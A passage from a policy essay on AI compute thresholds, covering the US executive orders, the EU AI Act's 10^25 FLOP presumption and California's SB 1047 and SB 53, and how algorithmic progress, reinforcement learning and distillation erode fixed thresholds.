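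The executive order required a developer above 10^26 operations to file a report, whereas the Diffusion Rule could impose the much heavier duty of getting a licence to move its own model abroad. Under Heim and Koessler's principle that cruder proxies should trigger lighter duties, the licence requirement needed more evidence than the reporting requirement. The Commerce Department had little more, because there were still hardly any models in that range to study. In May 2025 the department told its officials not to enforce the rule, including its control on model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

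California legislators used 10^26 in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and again in SB 53, which became law in 2025. Copying a federal figure helps developers, who already know how to calculate it and would have extra work if state and federal thresholds differed. But the order had labelled the value as temporary, and the federal department responsible for replacing it had no such role under either California bill.

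### The case for compute

The technical case begins with scaling laws. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many models of different sizes and found that a model's loss, or prediction error, falls as a power of compute:

loss ∝ (training compute)^−0.05

This holds when the developer divides the compute sensibly between a larger model and more data. Since 10^−0.05 is about 0.89, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Kaplan's runs were at least ten thousand times smaller than 10^26 operations, so extending the formula that far could easily have failed. The best evidence that it did not fail is OpenAI's 2023 report that the company had accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute.

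The concern is what a model can do, though, and loss predicts that much less reliably than compute predicts loss. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, whose smaller versions could barely add or multiply. The ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps are an artefact of marking answers only right or wrong, and that a finer measure would show steady improvement. The dispute may not matter much to a regulator, because a cyberattack also either works or fails. The smooth curve for loss doesn't show where a jump in ability will occur. Scaling laws are good evidence that a model trained with 10^26 operations will be more capable than one trained the same way with 10^25, but they don't show whether either is dangerous.

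Heim and Koessler accept most of this. They argue for compute because it can be measured early and checked by outsiders, whereas the better proxies cannot. There is also little historical data for estimating risk. They consider effective compute, which adjusts training compute for better algorithms, and suggest that it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance. But there is no agreed test to adjust against, and an outsider would need to see the developer's methods, so they advise regulators not to use it yet.

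### The case against

Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the fullest objections in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that scaling laws predict loss but don't reliably predict performance on actual tasks. She also objected that the order's threshold was based on speculation about the dangers of future models, since no model in use met it. Her main point was that the relation between compute and ability changes too quickly for any fixed number, because small models keep outperforming large ones.

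One of her examples was Falcon, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, which Meta's Llama 3 outperformed the next year with 8 billion. The parameter ratio, more than 20 to 1, overstates the drop in training compute because Llama was trained on 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion. The standard formula gives about 7 × 10^23 operations, the unit the order used, for Llama and 4 × 10^24 for Falcon. The newer model therefore needed about a fifth as many operations, which is still a large change for less than a year.

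Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker neglects the purpose of the thresholds, which is only to select models for a closer look. This answers her complaint about imprecision better than her complaint about speed, because a threshold that is a few years out of date may select the wrong models altogether. Hooker did not ask for thresholds to be abolished, but if governments were going to have them, she wanted them to be updated as the field changed and to combine compute with other measures.

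Dean Ball, a policy writer who later advised the Trump administration on AI, argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (April 2024) that a compute threshold rewards AI companies for something they were already trying to do. Compute is a cost, and AI companies want to spend less on it for any given result, whereas banks, which laws often regulate by size, generally want to grow. Ball mentioned a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 with roughly an eighteenth of its parameters, and a method from the Japanese company Sakana AI for merging existing open models into a better one with very little new training.

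The argument holds for all developers except the largest, which had mostly put the compute they saved into bigger training runs. But Ball's conclusion does not depend on them using less compute. If a government raises its threshold along with the largest runs, it supervises only the few companies that already test their models, while others reach the same abilities below the threshold. If it leaves the threshold where it is, it ends up supervising much of the industry. Ball considered both outcomes bad and wanted lawmakers to rely on existing law and voluntary technical standards.

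Ball was closer to Heim and Koessler on Executive Order 14110 than the titles of their papers suggest. Ball was willing to keep reporting requirements for the largest runs, and Heim and Koessler opposed using compute alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. They disagreed mainly about whether a threshold adopted for reporting would continue to be used only for reporting, and the Diffusion Rule supports Ball's worry that it would not.

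### Four sources of drift

Better algorithms are the source that researchers have measured most carefully. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) collected over 200 test results for language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval, 5 to 14 months). The table applies these rates to the three years after the order.

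| Time to halve the compute needed | Reduction over three years | Operations in October 2026 equivalent to 10^26 in October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 months | about 150-fold | 7 × 10^23 |
| 8 months | about 23-fold | 4 × 10^24 |
| 14 months | about 6-fold | 2 × 10^25 |

The lowest and highest results differ by a factor of about 25. A regulator who wanted the threshold to track a constant level of ability would know to lower it, but not whether to divide it by 6 or by 150. In addition, Ho's estimate is for loss, and the rate for dangerous abilities could be different.

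Later work has made correcting the threshold at a single rate look even less realistic. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the estimated gains in algorithmic efficiency by removing improvements one at a time from small models. The estimated gain between 2012 and 2023 was about 22,000-fold, but the improvements they tested accounted for less than a factor of 10. Most of the gain they could explain came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. If they are right, efficiency has improved much faster for large developers than for small ones. A threshold lowered at the average rate would then cover many small models that had not become much more capable.

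Reinforcement learning has more abruptly raised the capability that a given amount of compute can produce. In this later phase of training, the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers. DeepSeek's V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens, took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to pre-train. DeepSeek then applied reinforcement learning to it and reported in January 2025 that its score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The finished model, R1, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming. Both phases together took about 4 × 10^24 operations, a twenty-fifth of the order's threshold.

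In 2024 Heim and Koessler expected such later improvements to be worth at most 5 to 20 times the original compute, and thought these were unlikely to let a model skip several generations. They left the later phase out of the count partly because it used so little compute, at most about 14% of the amount used in pre-training in every case they knew of except a small robotics model. That reason no longer held by July 2025, when xAI said it had trained Grok 4 with reinforcement learning on the scale of pre-training. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that GPT-5 had taken less total training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had focused on the later phase. If so, a newer and generally better model could fall below a threshold that an older one exceeded.

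Commerce's 2024 proposal would have counted reinforcement learning, since it defined training as any process by which a model learns from data. But it applied the threshold to a "training run", so it was unclear whether a developer had to add together two runs that were each below 10^26.

A developer can also copy abilities from a large model into a small one by training the small one on the large one's answers, which is called distillation. DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, which then scored 72.6% on the AIME. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same Alibaba model, it reached only 47.0%. In *s1*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) trained another version of the Alibaba model on just 1,000 examples with reasoning written by a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips and raised the model's AIME score from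 26.7% to 56.7%. The chips could have performed at most 2.5 × 10^19 operations in that time, less than a hundred-thousandth of the number used in the model's original training.

Distillation makes compute a less reliable measure of the copy's abilities, but the copy needs a stronger model to learn from. A threshold that reliably catches the first model with a dangerous ability would therefore still give officials some warning before copies appear. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* similarly argues that, as efficiency improves, scrutiny of the leading developers gives everyone else time to prepare defences. That time may be short, since the distilled copies of R1 were free to download four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024.

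A training total doesn't include the compute spent when someone uses the model. The version of DeepSeek's model that scored 71.0% on AIME reached 86.7% when it made 64 attempts at each question and the answer was chosen by vote. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 went from 75.7% to 87.5% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, when its testers allowed it 172 times as much compute per puzzle. Gains like these are expensive, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could pay for them. Of the order's conditions, only the cluster limit had any bearing on this, because the hardware that trains a model can also run it.

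These effects cannot be multiplied together, because distillation is partly an algorithmic improvement itself and extra attempts help most on problems where a computer can check the answer. But all four reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. Compute is still a fair guide to which of two models is stronger if developers built them at about the same time with similar methods. It is a poor guide when the models were built years apart, and a threshold fixed in October 2023 relies on such comparisons. Heim and Koessler recommended a review at least every couple of months, but the versions of the 10^26 threshold that outlasted the order have not been reviewed nearly that often.

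### The federal approach in 2026

The Trump administration returned to the subject because of Anthropic's new model Mythos, which the company said in April 2026 was exceptionally good at hacking. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) recounts that Trump first delayed an order on advanced models, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. He signed a reduced version on 2 June.

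Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains no compute figure. It directs agencies to develop classified tests of cyber capability and a threshold for designating a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model meets that threshold. Developers can voluntarily have a model assessed and give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence.

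Testing the finished model avoids most of the drift described above, because an ability shows up in the results whether it came from pre-training, reinforcement learning or distillation. Secret questions are also harder to train for. But outsiders cannot check whether the tests measure real danger, and a developer cannot predict whether a model will cross the threshold. The tests cover only hacking, whereas Executive Order 14110 also covered biological weapons.

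The administration finished the voluntary framework in August. People briefed on it told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. "State of the art" moves with the technology, so nobody has to update it, but a model could drop out of scope just because a better one appeared, even if it was as dangerous as before. The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, although publishing a model's weights doesn't make it less capable of hacking. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text.

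By then the government had also used a much blunter method. On 12 June, ten days after the order, Commerce told Anthropic that it needed approval before foreign nationals could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026). Anthropic withdrew both models from public use. It said that officials believed they had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that the risk was no different from that of other models on sale, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. In a letter quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, Commerce later let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 without a licence. Both models were available again on 1 July.

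This was the first time the United States had enforced export controls on access to an AI model, according to Lawfare. The Diffusion Rule would have provided a ready-made legal category for model weights, but the administration had rescinded it a year earlier, as an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes. Commerce named two products instead. A control on a named model covers only that model, so its scope cannot change over time. However, other developers cannot tell from it whether their models will be next, and according to a second article in Just Security, it is unclear why the department singled out Anthropic.

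On 26 June 2026, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited until July for permission to go further. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the president, argues that the voluntary scheme had become compulsory in practice. The order's wording goes against that reading, but the sequence of events is hard to explain otherwise. Under the 2023 order, a developer could multiply its model's parameters by its training tokens and know before training whether it had to report, whereas OpenAI learned how widely it could release GPT-5.6 by showing the model to officials and waiting for an answer.

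## The EU AI Act's 10^25 presumption

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 US executive order. The order allowed the Commerce Department to revise its figure, while the act requires the European Commission to revise its own when advances in technology make it necessary. Negotiators settled on 10^25 in December 2023, and it was still in the law three years later, although France, Germany and a study for the Commission's research centre had all argued for a higher figure.

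### How Article 51 works

The EU AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Article 51 classifies some of these as models "with systemic risk", meaning roughly that they could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. A model can qualify in two ways.

The EU AI Act usually classifies a general-purpose AI model as posing systemic risk on the basis of its training compute. A model qualifies if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. This presumption is rebuttable. Article 52 lets a developer argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the model keeps its classification.

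The Commission can also designate a model of any size, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It must find, using criteria in an annex to the act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. It must also:

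- evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against intruders.

Most of these duties involve gathering information, so a crude trigger suits them. But they apply automatically, before any official has looked at the model, so 10^25 is more than a screening threshold. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, and *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

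Article 52 lets developers rebut the presumption only in exceptional cases, where something specific about a model makes it safe despite its size. A model that is merely a few years behind the frontier isn't exceptional once dozens of others are in the same position. Erben and colleagues also point out, in their compute study for the Joint Research Centre, that a developer may have to notify the Commission before training begins, when there is no model to test. The developer could then argue only from comparisons with existing models.

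In December 2023, the Commission explained that 10^25 covered the most advanced models of the day, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. Epoch AI later estimated that training took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10^25 for Gemini. The EU had therefore set its threshold just below the frontier, whereas the American threshold was above it. European officials could at least look at existing models, but nobody had shown that GPT-4 posed a systemic risk, or that a model trained with half as much compute did not.

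Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the threshold when this is necessary for it to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this by delegated act, so no new law is needed. The article gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as examples of developments that could call for a change. Better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes large training runs cheaper and more common. The article contains no rule for choosing between lowering and raising the threshold.

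### Two more numbers in the guidelines

In July 2025, two weeks before the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, the Commission published guidelines that added two compute figures. Under the first, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission described this as roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. By the standard formula, the data would come to about 17 trillion tokens:

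10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13

The Commission's April consultation draft used 10^22 FLOP. The Commission could raise the figure tenfold in three months because guidelines are not binding law and need nobody else's consent. The final version is also less mechanical than the 10^25 presumption. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech does not count as general-purpose. The criterion still covers many models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) put the number of models above 10^23 FLOP at 324 or more by May 2025.

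The other figure applies to companies that modify someone else's model. If a company uses more than a third of the original training compute to do so, it becomes responsible for the result as if it had built a new model. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so a third is about 1.3 × 10^25. A company could therefore use as much compute as it takes to train a systemic-risk model from scratch and still not count as the provider of a new one. If the original compute is unknown and the original model has systemic risk, the threshold is a third of 10^25 instead, or 3.3 × 10^24, so a company may become responsible sooner when the original developer hasn't published its training compute.

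Like other compute thresholds, the one-third rule can miss modifications that use little compute but have large effects. Turning DeepSeek's V3 into the much stronger R1 took only about a fifth of V3's training compute, so another company could have done it and stayed below one third. The Joint Research Centre's collection of expert studies includes a proposal to classify modified models by how much their behaviour has changed. That would be closer to the actual concern, but a company would have to run tests to find out whether the law applied to it.

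The guidelines also specify which compute counts toward the threshold. Following the act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before its articles), the Commission included compute used to generate synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. Erben and colleagues would generally exclude this compute, because synthetic data can be reused for other models and an auditor cannot easily tell which model wrote it. For a model assembled from several others, they would count only the compute of the largest component, so ten models of 9 × 10^24 FLOP each could be combined without crossing the threshold. They recognise this loophole and suggest closing it if developers start to use it.

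### The advice to move to 10^26

Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They argued that a threshold of 10^25 would cover too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk, and that the Commission should focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

The forecast of how many models would pass 10^25 is too uncertain to plan with. Across three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, its confidence intervals run from 25 to 2,007 models. Other evidence rules out most of that range. Epoch AI had already identified 33 models above the threshold by mid-2025, and the upper end would require several times as many models above 10^25 as Epoch AI had found above 10^23 a year earlier. A number in the tens or low hundreds is much more likely. That is still more than 20, so the weakness of the forecast does not undermine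 the recommendation.

The case for 10^26 rests on how many models officials can examine. The study offers no evidence that models become dangerous at 10^26 FLOP, and it acknowledges that the relationship between capabilities and systemic risk "remains poorly understood". US export limits on computers were likewise first meant to mark where danger began, and were later set by what officials could manage. A regulator that tries to evaluate every model will evaluate none of them well, so capacity is a legitimate reason to choose a threshold, but it doesn't show that the threshold measures risk.

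The recommended figure would also have gone out of date quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI's median projection was about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by 2030. The number of models would have passed the Commission's 20 within about two years of the change. The twice-yearly review is therefore the more important half of the advice. The compute used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year, roughly doubling every six months, so even a threshold reviewed that often needs to start with a twofold margin.

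Erben and colleagues also considered a threshold that would adjust itself, for example by staying at a tenth of the largest known training run. Applied to xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI put at 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, this rule would have set the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25 in early 2025, less than half the figure they recommended. The rule would need no review, and Epoch AI's projections imply that only about seven notable models in 2026 would be within a factor of ten of the largest run. But developers could not know the threshold in advance, because a competitor's next model might change it. Companies could also time their disclosures to influence it. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, which would cost more than either a formula or a fixed review date.

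### Why the threshold could move either way

Erben and colleagues argue that which way the threshold should move depends on its purpose. They distinguish two aims, which have come to require very different thresholds in the three years since negotiators chose 10^25.

Suppose that the aim is to identify the most advanced models. The largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, so the threshold should have risen with them:

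10^25 × 4^3 = 6.4 × 10^26

10^25 × 5^3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

Now suppose that the aim is to cover every model as capable as those that 10^25 FLOP could produce in December 2023. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it halves four and a half times in three years:

10^25 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4 × 10^23

These results differ by a factor of 1,400 to 2,800. The higher threshold would exclude Grok 3, the largest model on Epoch AI's list in mid-2025. The lower one would include the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which people run on laptops. The table adds the uncertainty about how fast algorithms improve.

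| Aim | Assumption | Threshold in December 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the largest training runs | Compute grows fivefold a year | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| Follow the largest training runs | Compute grows fourfold a year | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| Leave the number alone | – | 10^25 |
| Follow a fixed capability | Compute needed halves every 14 months | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Follow a fixed capability | Compute needed halves every 8 months | 4 × 10^23 |
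| Follow a fixed capability | Compute needed halves every 5 months | 7 × 10^22 |

On the fastest assumption, the threshold for systemic risk would already be below the 10^23 that makes a model general-purpose. At eight months per halving, the two thresholds would meet in about May 2028, and the act's distinction between ordinary and systemic-risk models would disappear. These lower figures are probably too low, because small models seem to have gained less from better algorithms than large ones, but the systemic-risk threshold would clearly still fall.

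The act supports both aims. Its definition of high-impact capabilities compares a model with the most advanced ones, and Article 51(3) refers to the state of the art, so a literal reading favours a threshold that follows the frontier. The purpose of the rules supports the other aim, because a dangerous model does not become safer when a more capable one is released.

However, danger depends on more than capability because, as Erben and colleagues note, society can adapt. Defenders may use AI to repair weaknesses that an earlier model could exploit, so a capability that was alarming in 2023 may come to matter less. This is a third reason to move the threshold, and it favours raising it. Nobody has a figure for the speed of adaptation comparable to the eight-month halving, and that speed surely differs between, say, software flaws and pathogens.

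The study favors aiming the threshold at frontier models. It recommends lowering the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower one would cover many old models, and it leaves the spread of dangerous capabilities to other tools, such as the Commission's power to designate models by decision. Relying on that power would demand a lot of the Commission, which would have to identify capable models below the threshold, such as R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 with less than half of 10^25 FLOP. With the threshold at 10^26, more models of this kind would be covered only if officials noticed them.

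According to the paper, compute thresholds would stop working altogether if developers stopped training larger base models and instead improved existing ones with little additional compute. The paper reported no sign of this in 2025. GPT-5 may have been an early sign, since Epoch AI thought it had taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

### The attempt to revise the number

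Luca Bertuzzi of the regulatory news service MLex reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief member states on 18 September.

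France had a clear interest in raising the threshold. According to Epoch AI's figures, Mistral, the leading French developer, had two models above it, at about 1.1 × 10^25 and 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and a threshold of 10^26 would have excluded both. Epoch AI listed no German developer above the threshold. The two governments and the Joint Research Centre study supported the same change for different reasons, and a self-interested argument can still be correct. By 2025 Mistral's models were far behind the frontier.

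The Commission was already preparing an "omnibus", a single bill to simplify several EU digital laws. It preferred to keep the threshold out of it, since the Commission could change the number by itself through a delegated act, whereas the bill would open the question to Parliament and the member states. The Commission published its AI proposal on 19 November 2025. *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*, a copy of the act marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the amendments, none of which changed the 10^25 figure.

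Reports of the Commission's next plans differ slightly. In February 2026 MLex obtained an internal list of the Commission's priorities for that year's secondary legislation, the detailed rules it adopts under the act. *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) lists the main items as enforcement procedures for general-purpose models, test environments for new AI systems and the supervisory role of the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. LexisNexis' summary of the MLex report, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), adds a review of the compute threshold. Both say the Commission had given low priority to the criteria for designating systemic-risk models.

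That choice matters more than the disagreement, because the standard defence of an imperfect threshold is that the Commission can designate dangerous models below it. In February 2026 the Commission was postponing work on such designations and had not committed to updating the threshold. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that two months later the Commission still had not done so, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 in the coming months.

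Parliament and the Council adopted the omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 8 July. It amends dozens of provisions of the AI Act but leaves Articles 51 to 55, which contain the threshold and the duties attached to it, unchanged. It also restates the Commission's power to change the threshold.

### Waiting for standards

The AI Act's separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a medical device, contain no compute threshold. They state what a system must achieve, such as accuracy and robustness, and leave the methods and measurements to technical standards. Those standards were late, and so were many of the national authorities meant to supervise the systems.

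Regulation 2026/1744 therefore postponed the duties. For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The stated reasons were that the standards and authorities were missing and that keeping the original date would have raised costs unjustifiably.

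In November 2025, the Commission had proposed that the duties start a set time after it confirmed that standards and other support were available, with the two later dates as a backstop. Parliament and the Council instead chose fixed dates, which companies can plan around but which apply even if the standards are not ready.

The delay avoided premature codification, but the loss of protection extends beyond the 16 months. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, though systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption also covers new units of the same type and model. Because a significant design change ends the exemption, companies have a reason not to improve their products. A company that puts recruitment software on the market in November 2027, for example, can keep selling it to private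 employers for years without meeting the requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

The rules for general-purpose models had no such delay, although the methods for testing those models were hardly more settled. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate systemic-risk models with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. A voluntary code of practice fills much of the gap left by the lack of agreed standards. The rules may have been treated differently because a developer can always calculate whether a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, even if the result reveals little about risk. With the high-risk rules, officials could see that standards were missing because companies had no way to show that they complied.

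### Models above the threshold in December 2026

The legal threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in early December 2026, as far as the published law shows. The July regulation left it unchanged, and a delegated act normally takes effect only after Parliament and the Council have had three months to object.

There is no reliable official count of the models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold. Epoch AI had identified 33 by mid-2025 and could not rule out another 22. Most of its estimates are rough because developers rarely publish the data needed to calculate training compute, and it classes only nine of the 33 as high-precision. For many of the others, Epoch AI worked backwards from benchmark scores, a method that was wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models with known compute. Six of the 33 are within 20% of the threshold. The Commission's guidelines accept a 30% error in a developer's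 own estimate, so even the developers might not be sure which side of the threshold some of these models are on.

The number has grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. If the number grew at a constant percentage rate from 33 in mid-2025 to that median, it would reach about 65 in December 2026. This is a rough interpolation between two sources that may count models differently, but it fits the other evidence better than either end of the Joint Research Centre forecast.

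Fewer models than that are subject to active duties. Some on Epoch AI's list may never have been on the EU market, and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth was still in training when Epoch AI listed it. Nearly all of the original 33 were released before 2 August 2025, so their developers have until August 2027 to comply, and many of the models will be out of use by then. An outdated threshold therefore mainly burdens developers of newer, medium-sized models, who must carry out systemic-risk assessments for products well behind the frontier. A large company that already assesses its best model should be able to assess a weaker one with fairly little extra work, but a smaller company has to build the whole process for a model that may never have been among the most advanced.

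The Commission has few people for the work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. With 65 models above the threshold, that is about one person for every two models. The July regulation requires adequate resources for the AI Office but makes them subject to the normal budget procedure, so it guarantees no particular sum.

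The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It is unclear from the public record whether the Commission has ever used its power to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP.

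## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on the most powerful AI models, and all three laws use the 10^26 figure from the 2023 executive order. California went first, and its legislators considered three options for who could change the figure. SB 1047 gave that power to a state agency, an early version of SB 53 gave it to the Attorney General, and the version of SB 53 that became law left it with the legislature.

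### SB 1047

In August 2024 the California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), by Senator Scott Wiener. The bill covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Training a covered model further, which is called fine-tuning, created a new covered model if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing more than $10 million. The bill also copied the executive order's definition of a computing cluster, which the Commerce Department proposed to change in September.

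These thresholds triggered much heavier duties than the reporting required by the executive order. The bill required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before they trained a covered model. It barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million in damage. From 2026, it also required them to hire an independent auditor every year. The bill's drafters had no better evidence for the 10^26 threshold than the White House had.

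From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have reset both compute figures every year, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. If it missed the deadline, the old figures would have stayed in force. The agency would have had to consider, among other factors, how much compute was used to train covered models that were likely to cause critical harm. Few compute rules require the regulator to check the threshold against evidence of danger, and this one did so only in part, because the factor was limited to covered models. A dangerous model trained with 10^25 operations would not have counted, under this factor, as evidence that the threshold was too high.

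The agency could change the compute thresholds but not replace them with another measure, because any new definition still had to include them. It also had no power over the dollar amounts, which would have risen with inflation. At the prices Heim and Koessler estimated, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024. If the computing a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, $100 million would buy about 3.4 × 10^26 by January 2027. The cost condition would therefore have raised the effective threshold without any decision by the agency, which could not have set it below that amount. DeepSeek's R1 would have cost about $3 million to train at the same 2024 prices, so no compute threshold could have brought it under the law. Critics argued that a bill that could not take in other measures might end up covering routine development while missing smaller models trained more efficiently,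 according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In the Governor of California's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he questioned regulating by the cost and number of computations instead of by a system's actual risks. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, and that a law aimed only at the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". This fairly describes what a compute threshold misses, but it is an argument for covering more models or using another measure, and Newsom did not name another measure. The law he signed a year later uses the same compute threshold and adds company revenue, which is also a measure of size. A crude trigger is easier to defend in that law because its requirements are much lighter.

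### The expert report

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts. In their June 2025 report, Bommasani and colleagues sort thresholds by what they measure:

- the developer, for example its number of employees;
- the cost of building the model, for example its training compute;
- the model itself, for example its benchmark scores;
- the model's impact, for example its number of users.

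Bommasani and colleagues compare these measures on how early a developer can know whether it meets the threshold, how easy they are to calculate, and whether outsiders can check them. Training compute does fairly well on all three, whereas benchmark scores and user numbers become available too late. Company size by itself is a poor guide, since a small company can train a powerful model and a large one may not. They therefore favour compute for now, preferably combined with other measures. They also recommend that legislators provide for replacing the measure as well as for updating its value, which SB 1047 did not do.

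The Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, agreed about compute in its comments on a draft of the report. It wanted more emphasis on updating, because any threshold "will inevitably become obsolete". It thought legislators should design definitions so that officials can change them quickly and easily.

### What SB 53 lost on the way

Wiener intended his next bill, SB 53, to follow the report. The July 2025 version, as described in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53* (2025), defined a "large developer" as anyone who had trained a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model) with more than 10^26 operations. From 2027 the Attorney General could replace this definition by regulation and revise it every year. The bill did not limit the new definition to compute, so the Attorney General could have adopted a better measure if one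 appeared.

The Attorney General could not use this power to extend the law to developers with few resources or to those well behind the frontier. If such developers turned out to pose a substantial catastrophic risk, the Attorney General had to send the legislature a proposal and wait for a new law. The Attorney General could therefore have corrected a threshold that covered too many companies much more easily than one that covered too few.

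A second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) of 11 September, lists the changes legislators had made to meet opponents' concerns. They had replaced the Attorney General's power to make regulations with a yearly report to the legislature, in which the Department of Technology would recommend changes. They had also dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They had added a $100 million revenue threshold over the summer, then raised it to $500 million. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025.

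Another of the changes affects which models the law reaches. In the July version, the threshold picked out companies, and a company's duties extended to all its foundation models unless it explained why some of them posed no material catastrophic risk. In the final version, the duties apply only to models that are themselves above 10^26. Suppose a large company distils its strongest model into one with 30 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

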